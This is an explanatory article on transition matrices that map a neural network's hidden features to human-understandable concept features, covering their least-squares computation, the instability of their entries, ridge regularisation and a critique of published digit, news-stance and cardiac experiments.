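# Transition matrices for interpreting neural networks in visual analytics: what they reveal and where they mislead

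## What is a transition matrix, and how does it differ from a confusion matrix?

In research on explaining neural networks, a transition matrix is a table of numbers that converts the features inside a trained network into features that people understand, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, a clinical measurement or the words of a news article. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't name the features the network computes along the way. A transition matrix relates those features to named quantities afterwards, without retraining the network. Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues proposed the method under this name in *Explainable Deep Learning* (2024), and the literature on it is still small. It is easy to confuse with two older objects, the confusion matrix, which counts a model's right and wrong predictions for each class, and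 the transition matrix of probability theory, whose entries are probabilities.

### From an image to a prediction

The appendix of *Explainable Deep Learning* describes a small network for images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 to 255 that gives its brightness. The image passes through two blocks of the same design. In each block, filters of 3 by 3 pixels slide over the grid and respond to local patterns, the network sets negative responses to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest response in every 2 by 2 patch. Pooling shrinks the grid from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14, and then to 7 by 7. The last layer of the second block has ten filters, so the block outputs ten grids of 7 by 7, or 490 numbers.

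Those 490 numbers are the image's hidden features, the values that a network computes for an input in an inner layer. They come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. To compute the class score for each of the ten digits, the network multiplies every hidden feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The digit with the highest score is the prediction. The hidden features differ from image to image, while the weights stay fixed after training. The paper calls the 490 numbers "weight coefficients", but they are feature values.

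A person can interpret the 490 numbers only in part. Each number's position shows which filter and which region of the image it belongs to, but it is harder to say what the filter responds to, because training optimizes for correct scores, not for features that a person could name. Suppose that slant and roundness both help to tell digits apart. A network could store slant in one feature and roundness in another, or it could store their sum in one and their difference in the other, and the last layer could produce the same scores either way. In the second case, each number would mix the two properties.

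Mathematicians call this a choice of basis, meaning the choice of axes along which to express the same information. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) defines a network's representation as a collection of features "expressed in an arbitrary latent basis", and concludes that changes in the internal numbers from layer to layer may reflect new axes rather than new features. "Arbitrary" is slightly too strong for the digit network, because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each axis separately, so some axes work better than others. But those axes need not match properties that people have words for.

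### One set of samples, two descriptions

Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, quote a definition of interpretation that fits the method well: the mapping of an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and text count as such domains under that definition, and abstract vector spaces do not. A transition matrix is a very literal way to build the mapping. One takes a set of samples, say m of them, and describes each sample twice. Matrix A has one row per sample and k columns, one for each hidden feature. Matrix B has the same samples in the same order and l columns, one for each concept feature, which is a measurement of the same input that a person can understand. The transition matrix T has k rows and l columns, and its entries make the following approximation as close as possible:

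A T ≈ B

The usual way to find T is least squares, using a pseudo-inverse in place of the ordinary inverse, which a matrix such as A does not have. Multiplying the hidden features of a new sample by T then gives estimates of its concept features.

For MNIST, A held 490 hidden features for each of 10,000 images, and B held the 784 pixel values of each image, so T had 384,160 entries. *Explainable Deep Learning* also describes an experiment on news articles, in which the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to judge whether an article agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated to it. The experiment used 768 hidden features from RoBERTa and 1,024 concept features. The concept features were scores for words, which rise with a word's frequency in the article and fall with the number of articles that contain it.

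The name comes from linear algebra, where a transition matrix converts a vector's coordinates from one basis to another. The paper calls its equation a usual "change of basis". A true change of basis loses no information, and an inverse matrix undoes it. But T is usually not square, so it has no ordinary inverse, and a concept feature need not be a weighted sum of hidden features. The residual is the part of a concept feature that the mapping does not account for. "Residual" also refers to the part of a class score that the concept features leave unexplained.

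In these papers, the "formal model" is the description by hidden features, and the "mental model" is the description by concept features. *Explainable Deep Learning* describes mental models as people's intuitive understanding of the world, and formal models as products of AI methods that people often cannot grasp intuitively. The calculation, however, does not involve measuring what a user has in mind. In the 2024 experiments, the mental model is the feature table of a simpler machine-learning model. For MNIST, the features are 784 pixels, which a person can see together as a picture but can hardly reason about one at a time.

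The medical version of the method fits the term better. *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features* (Barmak, Krak and colleagues, 2024) observes that a network often has no simpler counterpart from which to take B, and has specialists define the columns instead. An earlier conference version, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues, 2024), sets out the procedure. Specialists list the features by which they recognise each class, give the numerical range that indicates the class, and decide whether to obtain the values by formula, by eye or with another model. The paper also allows features that rest on intuition or that only very experienced specialists understand, so whether a feature is understandable depends on who is looking at it. It leaves the expert community to decide whether such features are transparent.

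Similar maps exist under other names. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) fits a "translation" matrix for language models, in which each row expresses one of the model's features in terms of labelled concept features. The labelled features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites hidden features so that only a few are active at once. Researchers have also long fitted such maps one property at a time, using probes, which are simple models that predict a property from hidden features. Each column of T is a linear probe, so research on the strengths and faults of linear probes is relevant to T.

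### Three matrices compared

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Entries | What one needs to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition matrix T | hidden features | concept features | any real numbers | both descriptions of the same samples |
| Confusion matrix | true classes | predicted classes | counts | true labels and predictions |
| Transition matrix of probability theory | starting states, or true labels | next states, or recorded labels | probabilities, with rows that sum to one | observed changes, or assumptions about them |

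Small invented examples make the differences plain. Take a network with three hidden features and two concept features, the stroke width of a digit in pixels and its slant in degrees:

| T | Stroke width | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden feature 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Hidden feature 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Hidden feature 3 | −1 | 4 |

An image with hidden features 2, 1 and 0.5 gets an estimated stroke width of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2 pixels and an estimated slant of 2 × (−2) + 1 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 degrees. If measurements with a ruler and protractor are 2 pixels and 11 degrees, the residual is zero for the width and 3 degrees for the slant. T gives the weighted sum of hidden features that best approximates each concept, and the residuals measure how good the approximation is.

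Now take a classifier that has to tell fours from nines, and 150 test images:

| Confusion matrix | Predicted 4 | Predicted 9 |
|---|---|---|
| True 4 | 90 | 10 |
| True 9 | 10 | 40 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal, 130 of 150. With two classes, people often call one positive and name the cells accordingly. If nine is the positive class, the table holds 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 90 true negatives. The table shows which classes the model mixes up and how often, but it contains nothing about slant, stroke width or any hidden feature.

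In probability theory, a transition matrix describes a system that moves between states, and the entry in row i and column j is the probability of a move from state i to state j. Each row sums to one because the system has to end up somewhere, even if it stays where it is. Researchers who study label noise, meaning wrong labels in a dataset, use the same form for the errors of the people or programs that assigned the labels:

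| Label-noise matrix | Recorded as 4 | Recorded as 9 |
|---|---|---|
| True 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| True 9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A transition matrix gives the probability of each outcome from a given starting point. For example, if the probability of going from four to nine is 0.03, we would expect about 30 of 1,000 images of a four to carry the label nine.

Dividing each row of a confusion matrix by its total gives it this form. The rows above become 0.9 and 0.1 for fours, and 0.2 and 0.8 for nines. These values estimate how likely each prediction is, given the true class. The result resembles the label-noise matrix only in form, because its numbers describe the model's errors rather than the labellers'.

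The same operation is not useful for T. The row for hidden feature 1 sums to −1.5, and dividing by that sum gives about −0.33 and 1.33. These add up to one, but they cannot be probabilities because one is negative and the other is greater than one. The sum also mixes pixels with degrees. The entries of T are conversion rates with units, so rescaling its rows changes the estimates it produces.

These objects are hard to tell apart by name. *ConceptFlow* (2025), a method for explaining image networks, also has a "concept transition matrix", which links the concepts of a filter in one layer to those of a filter in the next. The method starts from rank correlations between the concepts, normalises each row, and treats the result as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Despite the word "concept", this is a transition matrix in the sense used in probability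 theory. *SEMTRA* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses "semantic transition" to mean translating hidden representations into rules.

T and the confusion matrix also come from different parts of the network, and this matters more than their difference in form. Neither matrix determines the other. If an engineer replaces only the weights of the last layer, the hidden features and T stay the same, while the predictions and the confusion matrix may change completely. Conversely, two networks may make the same predictions from quite different hidden features, in which case they share a confusion matrix but have different transition matrices.

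### Visual analytics and maps on a plane

*Explainable Deep Learning* presents T as a method of visual analytics, in which a person explores data or a model through interactive displays combined with computation. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, reviewed 143 works in this field from 2016 to 2022, 81 of them specific to deep learning. They name three goals: understanding, diagnosing and refining models. They also distinguish a model's input, intermediate and output data. Hidden features are intermediate data, and a confusion matrix summarises output data.

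People can't view 490 dimensions directly, so such displays use dimensionality reduction, which turns each sample into a point on a plane and is meant to preserve some of the original structure. Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the samples along the two directions in which they vary most. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges the points so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. t-SNE mainly preserves groups of close neighbours, so the distances between far-apart groups in its plots mean little.

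In the procedure of Radiuk and his co-authors, the analyst first plots the rows of A and the rows of B as two separate maps, before fitting anything. The original paper uses MDS for this, and the medical one uses PCA or t-SNE. The analyst then checks that the samples form the same groups in a similar arrangement, apart from rotation. This is a sensible check for gross mismatches, but a weak one. Each map shows only two of many dimensions, so the maps can look alike even when A predicts B poorly. Comparing the mapped values with the measured ones, at the end of the procedure, is a more informative test.

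In *Explainable Deep Learning*, the analyst can also use T to define a boundary between classes. The analyst draws a line between two groups on the map, and T maps points on that line back to the original feature space, where they form the boundary. The paper tries this on the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers.

### Revealing information and explaining errors

Finding out what a transition matrix reveals about a network requires different evidence from finding out when it misleads someone who wants to know why the network made an error. The first depends on fidelity, which is how closely the mapped features, or a classifier built on them, match their target on data not used for fitting. The second depends on faithfulness, which is whether an explanation identifies what the network's decision depends on.

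A transition matrix can recover a property accurately even when that property didn't affect the network's decision. In the digit example, suppose that T estimates the slant of new images to within one degree. Its fidelity for slant is high, and the hidden features contain that information. But the last layer may combine those features so that slant doesn't affect any class score. If the network misclassifies a strongly slanted four as a nine, the mapped features will show the slant correctly, and a user may well mistake it for the cause. Under the criterion in *Explainable Deep Learning*, an explanation is good enough if it lets the end user trust the decision, so this user could be satisfied with the explanation while being wrong about what caused the error.

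## How is a transition matrix computed, and how should its entries be read?

The transition matrix T is computed by ordinary linear regression, run once for each concept feature, so its entries have the strengths and weaknesses of regression coefficients. Some entries are stable and easy to read, but others change size or even sign when the analyst adds a few samples, although the resulting estimates hardly change. The user who blames a four's slant for its misclassification is therefore reading more into T than the regression can support.

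### The least-squares solution

For any candidate T, the product AT holds the estimated concept features of all m samples, and B − AT holds the residuals. The least-squares solution is the T with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

That sum is a total over concepts, so the analyst can minimise it for each concept separately. Let b be one column of B, such as the measured slant of every sample, and let t be the matching column of T. The residuals are r = b − At. If we change t by some amount d, the sum of squares becomes

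‖r − Ad‖² = ‖r‖² − 2dᵀAᵀr + ‖Ad‖²

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If Aᵀr is zero, the middle term vanishes, and the last term can't be negative, so no change to t improves the fit. If Aᵀr isn't zero, a small enough step in its direction does improve the fit. The best t therefore satisfies Aᵀ(b − At) = 0, or

AᵀA t = Aᵀb

Statisticians call these the normal equations. They mean that if you multiply the residuals by any hidden feature's values and add up the products, you get zero, so the residuals have no linear relationship left with that feature.

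If no hidden feature is an exact weighted sum of the others, A has full column rank, and AᵀA has an inverse. Then t = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb, and for all the concepts together

T = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB = A⁺B

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A.

*Explainable Deep Learning* first states the problem as B = TA, which doesn't fit the sizes it gives for the matrices. T has l columns and A has m rows, so the product TA exists only if there are as many concept features as samples. Multiplying A from the left would also combine samples, when the aim is to combine features. This is a slip of notation, because the paper then uses A⁺B, which is the right solution for AT ≈ B, and its worked numbers follow from that. Barmak and colleagues repeat B = TA but map a new sample correctly, as b = aT, where a is the sample's row of hidden features and b is its row of estimated concept features. A programmer who copies B = TA will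 usually get an error message, but if the matrices are square, the code will run and produce a wrong T.

### Three samples by hand

Take three samples with two hidden features and one concept feature:

| Sample | Hidden feature 1 | Hidden feature 2 | Concept, measured | Concept, estimated | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |

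To get the last two columns, first compute AᵀA. Its diagonal holds the sum of squares of each hidden feature, which is 2 for both, and the other two entries hold the sum of their products, which is 1. Aᵀb is (3, 2). The normal equations are then

2t₁ + t₂ = 3
t₁ + 2t₂ = 2

and the solution is t₁ = 4/3 and t₂ = 1/3. T is the column (4/3, 1/3). The estimate for sample 3, for example, is 1 × 4/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3. Hidden feature 1 is present in samples 1 and 3, whose residuals are −1/3 and 1/3 and cancel out, and the same goes for hidden feature 2 in samples 2 and 3. So the normal equations hold, and no other pair of weights does better.

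Suppose we also measure a second concept, with values 0, 1 and 1. T gets a second column, (0, 1), and the first column doesn't change. An analyst can therefore add or remove concept features without changing the other columns. But adding or removing a hidden feature can change every entry in T.

### When AᵀA has no inverse

Hidden features often overlap, and AᵀA has no inverse when two filters respond in proportion to each other or when a filter never responds. It also has no inverse whenever there are fewer samples than hidden features, as in the MRI experiment of Barmak and colleagues, which had 100 samples and 1,024 hidden features. With so few samples, the fit can also be perfect without meaning much.

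The general solution uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits A into three factors, A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden features. The columns of U are matching patterns across the samples. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the samples extend along each direction. In these terms, the weights for one concept are

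t = (u₁ᵀb / σ₁) v₁ + (u₂ᵀb / σ₂) v₂ + …

Each term compares the concept with one pattern across the samples and divides by the singular value to get a weight for that direction. In the example above, the samples extend furthest along the direction in which both hidden features rise together (singular value √3) and less far along the direction in which one rises as the other falls (singular value 1). The first direction contributes (5/6, 5/6) to t and the second (1/2, −1/2), which add up to (4/3, 1/3) as before.

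If a singular value is zero, the samples don't extend along that direction, so the data can't determine its weight and infinitely many choices of t fit equally well. The pseudo-inverse gives such directions a weight of zero, which makes t as short as possible. In *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?*, Higham (2023) calls giving the shortest least-squares solution the most important property of the pseudo-inverse. *Least Squares Properties of Generalized Inverses* (Stanimirović, Mosić and Wei, 2021) covers the version for matrix equations, which is the one used to compute T.

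Choosing the shortest solution is a convenient convention that doesn't reflect how the network works. Suppose two hidden features are identical and the concept equals either of them. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit perfectly. The pseudo-inverse returns (0.5, 0.5), so a reader of T would see two features contributing equally, although the data are just as consistent with only one of them contributing.

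Both 2024 papers give the rule that every singular value above zero is replaced by its reciprocal when computing the pseudo-inverse A⁺. On a computer, rounding errors can turn an exact zero into something like 10⁻¹⁵, whose reciprocal would dominate T. Numerical software therefore treats values below a threshold as zero. Researchers should report this threshold because it affects the result. As Higham points out, computing A⁺ is usually unnecessary, because a least-squares solver can find T directly.

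### What an entry means

The entry in row i and column j of T is the change in the estimate of concept j when hidden feature i rises by one unit and all the other hidden features stay the same. The scikit-learn documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* calls this a conditional relationship, in contrast to the marginal relationship seen when plotting a single feature against the target, where the other features vary too.

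For hidden feature 2 in the three-sample example, the correlation with the concept, the entry in T and the coefficient from fitting that feature alone are all correct, but they differ because they measure different things. The concept is 1 when the feature is 0, and it also averages 1 when the feature is 1 (0 in one sample and 2 in the other), so the correlation is zero. The entry in T is 1/3. If we drop hidden feature 1 and fit the concept to hidden feature 2 alone, using the same formula, the coefficient is 1.

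An entry can even be large for a hidden feature that contains no information about the concept. Suppose hidden feature 1 stores the sum of a digit's slant and its roundness, and hidden feature 2 stores only the roundness. Slant is then feature 1 minus feature 2, so T gives feature 2 a weight of −1 for slant to remove the roundness from feature 1. Someone reading along the row for feature 2 would wrongly conclude that it detects a lack of slant.

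It is safer to read T by columns. Each column contains the weights for estimating one concept from the hidden features, and these weights make sense only together. For a particular sample, multiplying each weight by the sample's value for the corresponding hidden feature shows how much that feature contributes to the concept estimate. T is calculated without the class scores, so its entries can't measure how important a hidden feature or a concept was to the network's prediction.

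An entry describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same, which may never happen with real images. Neighbouring positions of the same filter tend to respond to the same pen stroke, so there may be no image in which only one of them changes. The entry is still a correct description of the linear map.

### Units, constants and overlapping features

The size of an entry depends on units. If we multiply hidden feature 2 in the three-sample example by ten, its entry falls from 1/3 to 1/30, while the estimates stay the same. If we record the concept in millimetres instead of centimetres, its whole column grows tenfold. Hidden features have no natural unit, so a large entry may only mean that the network stores that feature as a small number. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread over the samples. Each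 entry then gives the change in the concept for a typical change in a hidden feature. This makes the entries comparable, but they also come to depend on which samples the analyst chose.

When features are duplicates, their units affect how much each one contributes to the estimate, as well as the size of its weight. If we multiply the second of the two identical features above by ten, the shortest weight vector that still fits is (1/101, 10/101), so the second feature supplies about 99% of the estimate instead of half.

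The equation AT ≈ B has no constant term, so the estimate of every concept must be zero when all the hidden features are zero. This is reasonable for some concepts, but not for the volume of the heart's left ventricle, a concept feature in the MRI experiment that is never near zero in a living patient. The regression has to use the hidden features to produce the typical volume, so their weights reflect that volume as well as the differences between patients.

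In the three-sample example, adding a constant changes the solution to

concept = −1 + 2 × feature 1 + 1 × feature 2

The entry for hidden feature 2 has risen from 1/3 to 1. The fit is now exact, but three adjustable numbers can always match three samples like these. To include a constant, the analyst adds a column of ones to A or subtracts each column's mean from A and B before fitting. The formulas in the two 2024 papers include neither step. A hidden feature with the same nonzero value for every sample would also serve as a constant, but there is no guarantee that one exists.

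Nearly identical features cause the most trouble, because the formula still works and nothing looks wrong. Suppose two hidden features are both 1 in the first sample, and are 1 and 1.01 in the second. If the concept is 1 in both samples, the weights are (1, 0), so the concept equals the first feature. If the concept is measured as 1.05 instead of 1 in the second sample, the weights become (−4, 5). The 5% measurement error has made the concept five times the second feature minus four times the first, even though the two features are almost equal.

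Barmak and colleagues ask experts to choose concept features with little redundancy and multicollinearity, the statistical term for this kind of overlap. This makes the list of concepts shorter and clearer, but it doesn't stabilise T, because each concept has its own regression. Overlap among the hidden features makes the entries unstable, and the experts have no control over those features.

### Fifteen synthetic vectors

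*Explainable Deep Learning* includes a small synthetic example that shows most of these effects, although the paper doesn't discuss them. The example has three classes of five samples, and each sample has five hidden features and four concept features. The researchers computed T from three samples and then from nine. Each time, they used it to map all fifteen samples and measured the distance between the estimated and given concept values. For scale, the vectors of concept values have lengths of about 2.9 to 4.

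The first fit uses the middle sample of each class. The paper proposes using as few rows as there are classes or as many as there are training samples, so this is the minimum. The errors range from 0 to 0.922. They are zero at exactly the three fitted samples, but this is expected when each concept has five adjustable weights and only three samples to match, so it is not evidence that the fit is good.

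The other twelve errors are more informative. The largest are in class 2, where the third concept falls from 1.66 in the first sample to −0.24 in the last, but its estimate falls only from 0.95 to 0.65. T was fitted to one sample per class, so it captures where each class lies but very little about how samples differ within a class. On a two-dimensional map, the estimated points still land in the right groups, and the paper calls the result satisfactory. But the differences within a class may be what matters to a user who wants to understand one particular sample.

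The second fit uses the first, middle and last sample of each class. All fifteen errors now lie between about 0.06 and 0.21. The six samples left out of this fit have an average error of 0.14, down from 0.26 under the first fit. This is a real improvement, but the test is easy because each of the six lies at or close to the midpoint between two fitted samples.

None of the errors is zero any more, partly because a linear map always turns equal steps into equal steps. In class 1, the hidden vectors lie at equal steps along a straight line, so the estimates of the third concept fall by 0.15 each time, from −1.47 to −2.06. The given values drop quickly at first and then level off near −2. No choice of T can reproduce that curve, so the difference stays in the residual.

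Judging by the errors, then, the nine-sample matrix is clearly better. Its entries are another matter. These are the weights for the first concept under both fits, along with a third fit that isn't in the paper and that uses a remedy explained below:

| Hidden feature | Three samples | Nine samples | Nine samples, ridge (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.97 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 0.04 | −0.33 |
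| 3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −0.07 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.84 | −0.26 |

Hidden feature 4 has almost no weight in the first fit and by far the largest in the second, and hidden feature 2 changes sign. Someone who read the entries as importances would draw different conclusions about the same fifteen samples depending on the fit.

The singular values of the nine-sample matrix A, which are 8.67, 6.55, 5.96, 0.78 and 0.10, explain why. (The paper's appendix prints the fourth as 0.077947, but the reciprocal it gives, 1.2829, is that of 0.77947.) The three large values reflect the differences between the three classes. The fourth mostly reflects variation within class 2, which the first fit missed. The fifth corresponds to a direction, mainly along hidden feature 4, in which the samples barely differ.

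Each term in the formula for t divides by a singular value. If a disturbance of total size 0.1 in the nine concept values follows the pattern of the first direction, it moves the weights by 0.1 / 8.67, or about 0.01. If it follows the pattern of the fifth direction, it moves them by 0.1 / 0.10, or about 1, mostly in the weight of hidden feature 4. The disturbance can be measurement error or, in this example, curvature that a linear map can't reproduce.

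Without the fifth direction, the weight of hidden feature 4 in the nine-sample fit would be −0.09, close to the −0.07 of the first fit, and the other four weights would also be close to their earlier values. Yet the estimates of the first concept for the nine samples would typically change by only about 0.08. The samples hardly extend along that direction, so even a large weight there has little effect on them. Unreliable entries can therefore still give good estimates, but a new sample that did extend along the fifth direction would get a very different estimate.

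The test that the paper recommends would not have detected the problem. It treats the simple formula as safe if the determinant of AᵀA, which is zero when the matrix has no inverse, is not close to zero. For the nine samples, the determinant is about 695. But it depends on the units. Dividing all the hidden features by ten would reduce it to about 0.00000007 without changing the overlap between features. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, is unchanged by this rescaling. Here it is about 87, so disturbances in the weakest direction affect the weights 87 times as much as disturbances in the strongest.

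### Ridge regularisation

The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

‖AT − B‖² + λ‖T‖²

where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The solution is

T = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀB

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λ to the diagonal guarantees that the inverse exists, even with duplicate features or too few samples. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches A⁺B.

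In terms of the SVD, ridge replaces each multiplier 1/σ by σ/(σ² + λ). For the nine synthetic samples and λ = 0.1, the multipliers change as follows:

| Singular value | Multiplier without ridge | Multiplier with ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 8.67 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 6.55 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| 5.96 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.91 |

With ridge, the strong directions barely change, the fourth loses about a seventh of its weight, and the fifth loses nine tenths. The weight of hidden feature 4 drops from 1.98 to 0.10, and all the other weights move back towards those of the three-sample fit. For the first concept, the typical error rises from 0.07 to 0.10 on the nine fitted samples but falls from 0.08 to 0.06 on the six other samples. Ridge is meant to produce this pattern, though six samples that lie between fitted ones are weak evidence.

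Ridge shrinks weights towards zero whether the direction carries noise or real variation, so a larger λ would start to erase the variation within class 2 as well. It also depends on units, because a feature stored as small numbers needs large weights and is penalised more. Analysts therefore standardise the hidden features first and leave the constant out of the penalty. They usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest error on held-out samples.

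Neither of the two 2024 papers includes a ridge penalty in its formulas. Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Transition Matrices for Explainable Deep Learning*, add a different penalty, which discourages a T whose explanations fail to rotate with the image. They set its strength to 0.5 using validation data, and one peer reviewer objected that there was no principled way to choose it where labelled data are lacking. Choosing the ridge strength, λ, presents the same difficulty. Even with a well-chosen λ, ridge makes the weights steadier but doesn't make them the only weights that fit. With two identical hidden features, for example, it still splits the weight evenly between them.

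## What have the published experiments shown?

The published experiments show that a transition matrix can recover a fair amount of understandable information from a network's hidden features, but most lack the comparisons needed to tell whether that information reflects what the network learned. In three of the four main experiments, the score also depends on a classification step that the papers don't fully describe. All four test the estimates that the matrix produces, so the instability of its entries doesn't undermine their results.

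*Explainable Deep Learning* reports the experiments on digits and news articles, and Barmak and colleagues report the two on heart disease. (A smaller experiment on the Iris flowers involves no neural network.)

| Experiment | Samples used to fit T | Hidden features | Concept features | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 images | 490 | 784 pixels | SSIM 0.697, PSNR 17.94 dB |
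| News articles (FNC-1) | 10,000 headline and article pairs | 768 | 1,024 word scores | macro F1 77.76% |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 52,180 beats | 8,192 | 3 clinical signs | kappa 0.89 |
| Heart scans (MRI) | 100 patients | 1,024 | 20 measurements | kappa 0.80 |

### Handwritten digits

In the MNIST experiment, the researchers applied the fitted T to the hidden features of 1,000 test images. The concept features are pixels, so each set of estimates forms a picture, which they compared with the original image using two measures.

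The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, here 255, and PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller. The test digits had a mean PSNR of 17.94 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 32 brightness levels out of 255. The worst digit scored 11.46 dB, or about 68 levels, and the best scored 24.08 dB, or about 16 levels.

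The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images x and y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

μ is an image's average brightness and σ² is its variance, which measures contrast. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the same pixels are bright in both images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical images score 1. A copy with the same pattern and average brightness but half the contrast scores about 0.8. The test digits had a mean score of 0.697. Half scored between 0.643 and 0.758, and the full range was 0.352 to 0.898.

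The reconstructed digits have the right shape, size and position, but some have rough edges, uneven line thickness or stray spots in the background. *Explainable Deep Learning* calls them "high-fidelity reconstructions" in its abstract, but its results section interprets their SSIM as "a rough similarity", which fits the numbers better.

T achieves a PSNR of about 18 dB, compared with roughly 12 dB for guessing the average MNIST image every time, so its squared error is about a quarter as large. This clear gain holds on images that the researchers didn't use to fit T.

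T reconstructs each image by combining 490 fixed pixel patterns, one for each hidden feature. PCA finds the patterns that reconstruct the fitted images with the smallest squared error, so 490 principal components can't do worse than T on those images. About 150 components are enough to capture 95% of the variation in MNIST, which corresponds to nearly 25 dB. So 490 numbers can describe a digit far more accurately than these hidden features do, at least through a linear map, although PCA has the advantage of direct access to the pixels.

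An untrained network would be the most useful baseline. The 784 pixels divide into 49 blocks of 4 by 4, and the network has ten hidden features centred on each block, so it isn't surprising that they allow a rough estimate of the block's sixteen pixels. A network with random filters would have the same layout, and its features would probably also allow a recognisable reconstruction.

The paper doesn't report this test, although it would be easy to run. If the untrained network scored about as well as the trained one, the reconstruction would mostly reflect the network's architecture. If it scored better, training would have removed visual detail that isn't needed to tell the digits apart. In that case, a better classifier could produce a worse reconstruction, so reconstruction quality wouldn't measure how well T explains the network.

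The output is also of limited practical use. A user who wants to know why the network classified an image as a nine already has the image, and T returns a blurrier copy. The copy may show which details the network has lost, but not which of the remaining details favoured a nine. The experiment provides good evidence that much of the image can be recovered linearly from the hidden features, but it supports few other conclusions.

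### Headlines and articles

In the second experiment, RoBERTa judges an article's stance towards a headline. The experiment uses FNC-1, a dataset of about 50,000 headline-article pairs from the first stage of the Fake News Challenge. The article is unrelated to the headline in about 73% of the pairs, discusses its claim in 18%, agrees with it in 7% and disagrees in 2%.

With such uneven classes, plain accuracy is misleading, so the researchers use F1 scores. For each class, precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's cases that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

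F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, weighted equally. A program that always answered "unrelated" would be right 73% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 21%. The researchers also report weighted accuracy, which gives a quarter of the weight to telling related from unrelated pairs and three quarters to identifying the exact stance of related pairs.

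The closest comparison is with an earlier RoBERTa system by Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues, whose design the researchers followed for their own network. All scores are percentages:

| System | Agree | Disagree | Discuss | Unrelated | Macro F1 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier RoBERTa system | 69.02 | 60.43 | 78.26 | 93.35 | 77.71 | 89.42 |
| With transition matrix | 68.96 | 60.44 | 78.22 | 93.37 | 77.76 | 89.38 |

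The macro scores don't match the averages of the class scores. The macro scores put the new system slightly ahead, but its four class scores average 75.25, against 75.27 for the earlier system. The two systems perform almost identically by either measure.

It is much less clear what that similarity means, because T outputs 1,024 estimated word scores rather than a stance. Another step must convert those scores into one of four answers, and *Explainable Deep Learning* doesn't describe it. The code in the paper's GitHub repository may show how this is done, but the similarity can't be interpreted from the paper alone.

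One possibility is that the researchers trained a new classifier on the estimated word scores. In that case, a similar result would be almost guaranteed. Let a be the row of 768 hidden features for a pair, and let W be the weights of RoBERTa's last layer, so that the class scores are aW plus a constant. The estimated word scores are aT. If no row of T is a weighted sum of the others, T has a pseudo-inverse T⁺ for which TT⁺ is the identity matrix. A new classifier with weights T⁺W then gives

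(aT)(T⁺W) = aW

which are exactly RoBERTa's original scores. This works because T turns 768 numbers into 1,024 and so needn't lose any information. A random matrix of the same size would also preserve the scores, although its 1,024 outputs would have nothing to do with words. Under this design, the F1 score would test whether information survives the mapping, but not whether the estimated word scores are accurate or relevant to the stance.

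A stricter test would train a classifier on the real word scores and then give it the estimated ones. I would expect a much lower score, since the challenge's baseline and top three systems have macro F1 scores of only 52% to 58% in the paper's comparison. Word counts are also a poor basis for this task. According to the methods section, the word scores come from the article, so an article paired with two headlines would have the same scores both times, even if it supported one and contradicted the other. The results section mentions processing the headlines too, but not how they enter the 1,024 features.

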